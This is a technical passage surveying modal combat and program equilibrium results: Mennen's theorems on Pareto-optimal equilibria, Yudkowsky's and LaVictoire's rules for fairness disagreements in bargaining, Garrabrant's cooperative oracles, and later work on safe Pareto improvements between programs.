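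Y′ has to recognise X by its behaviour. For any agent that isn't equivalent to X, there is some third agent against which the two act differently. Y′ tests its opponent against enough of these third agents to tell X apart from a large finite set of other agents the first player might submit. It acts like Y until the results rule out every agent in the set, and then it defects. The first player may use infinitely many agents, but a finite set can cover nearly all the probability, so any losses against the rest are smaller than the gain against X.

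The first player's other agents can't punish Y′ for defecting against X. To do so, they would have to test how Y′ acts against X, and an agent can only run such a test with agents of lower rank than its own. No agent that the player submits has a higher rank than X, so none of them can run this test. In Theorem 3, by contrast, for any given agent there are always others further along the sequences that check how the opponent treats it. If the sequences ended, player 2 could safely refuse to lose to the last agents.

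Each agent in Theorem 3 has a finite rank and a finite definition, even though the ranks have no upper bound. Kramár's *Infinite Modal Combat* (2015) instead studies families of agents that refer to one another endlessly, without reaching a simplest one.

### Randomising agents do not remove the need

The limit of 2 in Theorem 4 applies to deterministic agents. Mixed-strategy modal agents can do better even at rank 0. Following the construction in Theorem 6, each player could submit an agent that cooperates with probability 4/7 if the other provably does the same, and otherwise defects. This is a Nash equilibrium that gives each player 23/7. It isn't Pareto optimal, because the players could get 5 each by randomising over agents.

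Theorem 7 shows that no equilibrium with mixed-strategy agents of bounded rank is Pareto optimal in this game. The proof first shows that the Pareto optimal outcomes are exactly those in which the players' payoffs total 10. If player 1 submits X1, and player 2 submits Y1 with probability p/10 and Y2 otherwise, their average payoffs are p and 10 − p. The players can therefore divide 10 in any proportion, and whenever their payoffs total less than 10, some such division is better for both.

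The total is 10 only if one player is certain to exploit the other. If either agent randomises its action, there is some chance that both cooperate or both defect, because the two actions are drawn independently. The players therefore need deterministic agents to get a total of 10, and at least one player then averages 5 or more. By Theorem 4, this is impossible in an equilibrium with agents of bounded rank.

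With unbounded rank, the natural candidate is the equilibrium from Theorem 3. However, Mennen proved that theorem only for deterministic agents, and the post doesn't show that the equilibrium still holds when a player can deviate to an agent that randomises, such as one that accepts a loss only 90% of the time. The proof does seem to carry over if "plays C" and "plays D" in the formulas mean playing that action with probability 1, since an agent that only sometimes accepts a loss would then fail the check.

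### Two open questions

Mennen ends with two questions about mixed-strategy modal combat. The first is whether randomising over agents of bounded rank can produce an equilibrium whose payoffs the players couldn't get in an equilibrium where each submits a single agent. If it can't, 23/7 each is the best even split that agents of bounded rank can sustain in the modified prisoner's dilemma. The second is whether every game has a Pareto optimal Nash equilibrium when agents can randomise.

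Mennen had planned to treat a yes to the second question as a good sign for modal combat as a model of coordination, and a no as a sign that it works well only for the prisoner's dilemma. After proving these theorems, Mennen thought it plausible that the answer is yes but that some games need agents of unbounded rank, and was unsure how to interpret that. In such a game, an equilibrium would exist mathematically, but each player would have to choose from an infinite list of ever more complicated agents.

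Neither question seems to have been answered since. A comment under the post called modal combat "increasingly deprecated" compared with studying decision theory using logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign probabilities to statements not yet proved or disproved. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, cites the post only as an exception to the usual focus on deterministic agents. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, propose adding a third action to the prisoner's dilemma to begin extending the theory to games with more than two actions. The open problem about cooperating programs in Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026) concerns the length of proofs in the bounded form of Löb's theorem, not equilibria in other games.

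## How does this compare with modal bargaining and later work?

Theorem 6 improves on an existing equilibrium only if all the players' agents aim for the same improvement. There are usually many possible improvements, and agents that insist on different ones get none of them. Mennen did not try to solve this selection problem. Patrick LaVictoire, who co-wrote the 2014 paper on the prisoner's dilemma, had already worked on it with what he called modal bargaining agents.

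### How many deals programs can sustain

A folk theorem in game theory shows that a very wide range of outcomes can be stable. Moshe Tennenholtz proved one for programs that read each other in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each program plays its part in an agreed outcome if the others have the expected text, and otherwise punishes the player who deviated. This works for any outcome that gives each player at least as much as the punishment would. With one program per player and private randomisation, every payoff from 1 to 23/7 for each player is stable in the modified prisoner's dilemma.

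Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet proved a stronger result for two-player games in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010) by letting players also randomise over the commitments they submit. Two private coin tosses can then form a joint lottery that neither player can rig, as with Mennen's X1, X2, Y1 and Y2. In the modified prisoner's dilemma, this makes stable every division of 10 that gives each player an average of at least 1.

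Programs that compare texts can easily secure such a lottery. Each player tosses a coin to choose between two programs, and all four programs defect against any program not on a shared list, so DefectBot earns 1. Modal agents can't recognise a program by its text, which is why Theorem 3 needs infinite sequences of agents that test how their opponents treat other agents.

Theorem 6 also differs from the folk theorems in its threat. Its agents threaten to return to an earlier equilibrium instead of imposing the harshest available punishment, so they can sustain only deals that leave nobody worse off than in that equilibrium. Most games still have many such deals.

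### Yudkowsky's rule for disagreements about fairness

LaVictoire's agents use a rule that Eliezer Yudkowsky, another co-author of the 2014 paper, proposed in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). Yudkowsky's example is a four-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the players get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Over the four rounds, two players who always defect get 8 each, and two who always cooperate get 12 each.

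Suppose the second player offers to cooperate in three rounds if the first cooperates in all four. The first would get 9 and the second 14. Accepting is better for the first player than the 8 it would get by refusing, but a player whose code shows that it would accept can expect to receive only offers like this one. However, a player who refuses everything except 12 each gets only 8 against someone who honestly believes that a split of 11 and 13 is fair.

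Yudkowsky's solution is for the first player to accept something like 10 for itself and 11 for the second player. The first player considers this unfair, but the second player gets less than the 12 it would get at the outcome the first player considers fair, so it gains nothing by exaggerating what is fair. In general, a player should accept less than its fair share only if the other player also gets less than the first considers fair.

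In LaVictoire's version, an agent accepts any deal that gives its opponent no more than the agent's own fair point does. Suppose the fallback equilibrium pays (0,0) and the best available deals are (2,3), (3,2) and mixtures of the two. If player X considers (3,2) fair and player Y considers (2,3) fair, each accepts deals that give the other at most 2. The best deal acceptable to both is (2,2), which gives each player what they would have received at the other's fair point.

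This outcome is inefficient, since a coin flip between (2,3) and (3,2) would give each player 2.5 on average. But averaging the players' claims would reward exaggeration. If both players honestly considered 2.5 each fair, X could claim (3,2) and get 2.75. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the same false claim leaves X with 2.5 and reduces Y's payoff to 2.

X neither gains nor loses from the false claim. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post disagreed about whether this is good enough. Stuart Armstrong had proposed this version, in which each player gets exactly what the other considers fair for them. One commenter objected that an even slightly spiteful opponent would exaggerate, because it could harm the other player without losing anything. Yudkowsky's own version has a small penalty, so that the more a player's demands reduce the other's payoff, the less that player gets. If both players are honest, however,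 the penalty just destroys value, and another commenter argued that players who reliably refuse to give in to blackmail should set it to zero.

The rule does not determine what is fair. Utilities have no common scale, so "equal shares" has no fixed meaning, and Yudkowsky assumes that each player has some notion of a fair outcome. LaVictoire considered the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over the fallback and picks the same outcome even if either player's utilities are rescaled. But other theorists define fairness differently, so agents still need a way to deal with disagreement about fairness.

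### Turning the rule into modal agents

To build agents that follow this rule, LaVictoire assumes the game has a unique Nash equilibrium to fall back on and the players share a source of randomness so they can mix deals. A modal agent can consider only finitely many deals, so LaVictoire draws a grid through the payoffs of the efficient pure outcomes and uses the grid points the players can achieve. In the example, these are (3,2), (2,3), (2,2) and the fallback.

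The agents then need to try the deals in a suitable order. Benja Fallenstein, another co-author of the 2014 paper, suggested that both use the same order, starting with the points the most grid lines away from the fallback. An agent skips any deal it finds unacceptable. At the nth deal, it looks for a proof in PA+n that its opponent will play its part, and plays its own part if it finds one.

PA+1 is Peano arithmetic with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, PA+2 adds that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. PrudentBot's second condition is already a search in PA+1. In terms of worlds, a proof in PA+n requires a statement to hold at every earlier world except worlds 0 to n−1. Suppose that the agreed order is (3,2), (2,3), (2,2). X tries the first deal in PA+1 and the third in PA+3, while Y tries the second in PA+2 and the third in PA+3:

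| World | X plays its part in | Y plays its part in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3,2) | (2,3) |
| 1 | (3,2) | (2,3) |
| 2 | (2,2) | (2,3) |
| 3 and later | (2,2) | (2,2) |

At world 2, X sees that Y did not play its part in (3,2) at world 1, so X moves on to (2,2). Y gives up on (2,3) one world later. When searching for (2,2), both ignore everything before world 3, so their earlier disagreement doesn't matter and their agreement on (2,2) holds from then on.

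If both agents used plain Peano arithmetic for every search, they would get nothing. Their disagreement at world 0 would also prevent a deal on (2,2), and both would play the fallback from world 1 onward. Peano arithmetic can't prove that one of its own proof searches fails, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. So an agent that uses only Peano arithmetic can't prove that its opponent has given up on one deal and moved on to the next.

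The method also works for more than two players. Each player has a fair point and accepts only deals that give every other player no more than that point does. Each player ends up with the lowest payoff that any of the others considers fair for it.

### Agreeing on an order

Fallenstein's method needs both agents to know the same order before they start. This is easy to arrange if the players can communicate and don't care which order they use. But if both are generous, they do care. Suppose that X considers (2,3) fair and Y considers (3,2) fair. Both then accept both deals, and they settle on whichever comes first in the order. X would prefer (3,2) to come first, and Y would prefer (2,3).

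If each agent uses the order that favours it, they reach neither of these deals. Each begins with its own favourite and switches to the other's at world 2, so they fail to agree both times. From world 3 onward they settle on (2,2), which comes third in both orders.

Jessica Taylor suggested that each agent accept only deals that give neither player more than that agent's own fair point does. Both agents then accept only one efficient deal, so the order no longer matters, but the players lose whatever they were generous about. In the example they would get (2,2) again. One participant in the discussion pointed out that if two people dividing a dollar each offered all of it to the other, they would have to burn it.

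Another participant proposed a scheme without a grid. Each agent names the payoff it will take, and both get 0 if the two payoffs are incompatible. The agents first try large multiples of their own claims and work downward. If even the unscaled claims are incompatible, they go through a list of decreasing values for the product of their payoffs, and at each value, each agent considers the division it finds fair.

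In the original example, where the listed products are 6, 4 and 0, both agents settle on a payoff of 2 in PA+5. If both are generous and claim only 2 when 2.5 each is possible, a list of ten products lets them scale their claims up to exactly 2.5. The agents only need to agree in advance on the list of products, which is simpler than agreeing on an order of grid points. They would not need the search if they told each other beforehand what they considered fair. One participant resisted this because the aim was for agents to work out as much as possible from each other's code, as two FairBots written in different programming languages can.

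A later proposal in the same discussion, which its author credited to a conversation with Mennen, replaces the agreed order with random draws. Each player draws a long sequence of deals from those it accepts, each with probability proportional to e^(Ku), where u is the player's own payoff from the deal and K is a positive constant. The player then submits a deterministic agent built from this sequence. At step i, the agent takes its part in the ith deal if PA+i proves that its opponent will respond by taking the other part.

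With K = 2 in the original example, X draws (3,2) about 88% of the time, Y draws (2,3) equally often, and each draws (2,2) about 12% of the time. At each step there is a 1.4% chance that both draw (2,2), so they have almost a 99% chance of doing so within 300 steps. They could also both draw the fallback, but this is about 3,000 times less likely at each step. A larger K makes poor deals even less likely but means a longer wait.

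The proposal also requires injectivity, meaning that different stopping times lead to different outcomes. If a deal appears twice in an agent's sequence, the agent's action alone doesn't show when it stopped, and the proof about its opponent's response may fail. The proposal's author pointed to a way of modifying the agents to meet this condition.

### Different aims

LaVictoire and Mennen would judge the outcome (2,2) differently. It's stable, because neither player's agent ever accepts a deal that gives the other player more than 2. But it isn't Pareto optimal, so it doesn't meet Mennen's standard. LaVictoire accepts the loss of efficiency so that players have no reason to make greedy demands.

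Mennen asked only whether efficient equilibria exist, so agents built as in Theorem 6 can fail to agree on one. They lose nothing if both aim for the same efficient deal, but both get 0 if one aims for (3,2) and the other for (2,3). LaVictoire's agents can handle this disagreement, but they rely on shared randomness and a unique fallback, neither of which Mennen assumes.

### From proofs to probabilities

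The commenter who called modal combat "increasingly deprecated" cited the problems Mennen had found as a reason, and wasn't sure the work was worth developing further. A comment on Arbital's article about modal combat takes a similar view. Its author thought the evidence suggested that there was no deeply useful notion of a best modal agent, and that logical inductors could do more than provability logic. The same commenter considered modal combat still useful for illustrating a few ideas, but no longer essential to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's research.

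A few months after Mennen's post, Scott Garrabrant developed Yudkowsky's rule without provability logic in *Cooperative Oracles* (2017). The players' programs can query an oracle for the probabilities of everyone's actions, including actions that depend on the oracle's own answers. Each player has a set of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. The oracle chooses an outcome that is Pareto optimal among those in every player's set.

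Garrabrant has to show that such an outcome exists. Whatever the others do, a player must have some response that leaves it unexploited. These responses must form a convex set (any mixture of two acceptable responses is also acceptable), and they must not change abruptly as the others' probabilities change. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, also a standard tool for proving that Nash equilibria exist, then guarantees at least one outcome acceptable to everyone. The set of acceptable outcomes is closed and bounded, so one can maximise the first player's utility over it, then the second's among the outcomes that remain, and so on. The result is Pareto optimal among the acceptable outcomes.

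In one of Garrabrant's examples, two players would get 1 each if both always cooperated. Each thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each therefore lets the other have at most 0.8, and as a small penalty lowers that limit by 0.1 for every unit its own payoff falls short of 1.1. Each then gets u = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − u), so u is 23/30, or about 0.77. Without the penalty, they would get 0.8 each.

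Garrabrant replaces Mennen's provability tests with direct access to probabilities, and has the oracle coordinate the players instead of leaving coordination to their programs. The selection problem can still arise. If one player refuses to be exploited and the other is content to cooperate whatever the first does, every outcome in which the second player cooperates is acceptable and Pareto optimal, so the oracle chooses among them arbitrarily.

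### Limited proofs, simulations and different theories

Mennen assumes that agents can search through proofs of any length. A year before Mennen's post, Andrew Critch proved a bounded form of Löb's theorem that removes this assumption for FairBot. The step in Theorem 6 where all the agents adopt the improvement uses the same kind of reasoning, so a bounded version seems possible. It is less clear what would replace the messages that the agents send through early worlds, because those worlds are part of the method for evaluating unlimited searches.

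Programs can also simulate each other instead of using proofs. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld described a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. Two such programs cooperate, because the chain of simulations ends as soon as one of them cooperates without simulating. Cooper and colleagues study programs of this kind but give them a shared random sequence, whereas Mennen assumes that all random draws are private.

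Mennen later also dropped the assumption that all agents reason in the same system. An agent with a powerful theory may reach conclusions that a weaker agent has no grounds to trust. Mennen proposes that the stronger agent commit to a weaker theory that the other agent can prove sound. It has to do this quickly enough for the other agent to confirm the commitment by simulating the decision. LaVictoire's agents face a related problem, since each has to search for a deal in a system that fits the other's search.

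### Bargaining without a shared equilibrium

Players who choose separately may predict each other wrongly and fail to reach a Nash equilibrium, each making a demand that the other refuses. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024), Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton drop the assumption that players know each other's strategies and ask what each player would choose given its own beliefs.

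In their example, two countries want to divide a territory worth 100, and a war would leave each of them 50 worse off in expectation. Either country would rather give up the territory than fight, but if both demand all of it, they go to war. To avoid this, each country submits a program that first works out what their usual strategies would lead to. Each program also has a set of outcomes it would accept instead, and this set can depend on the other program. If the two sets overlap, the programs switch to an efficient outcome in the overlap.

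Macé and colleagues argue that each player has reason to include enough outcomes in its set to guarantee everyone at least what they would get in their least preferred efficient outcome. In the war example, neither country does worse than it would by giving up the territory. In the game with deals (2,3) and (3,2), the guarantee is (2,2), which is also the result under Yudkowsky's rule, but here the players don't need any notion of fairness.

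The guarantee doesn't help in the modified prisoner's dilemma, because each player's least preferred efficient outcome is being exploited and getting 0, and playing DefectBot already guarantees 1. The guarantee matters only in games like the one about war, where failing to agree can be worse for everyone than any efficient outcome.

The argument also requires each player to believe that the other won't become less accommodating in response to a larger set of acceptable outcomes. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that this belief is questionable under the paper's definitions, because the other player might gain by doing so. The authors have suggested a fix in which a program adds the extra outcomes only if its opponent doesn't penalise it for this, but they aren't confident that it works. In July 2026 they also toned down their claims about how plausible the assumptions are.

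Their result belongs to research on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to players' bargaining strategies that leave everyone better off whatever the original strategies were. The Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on them in April 2026, aiming to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems. According to the agenda, one advantage of these improvements is that the parties need not agree on what is fair, but AI systems or the people overseeing them might make commitments that rule the improvements out.
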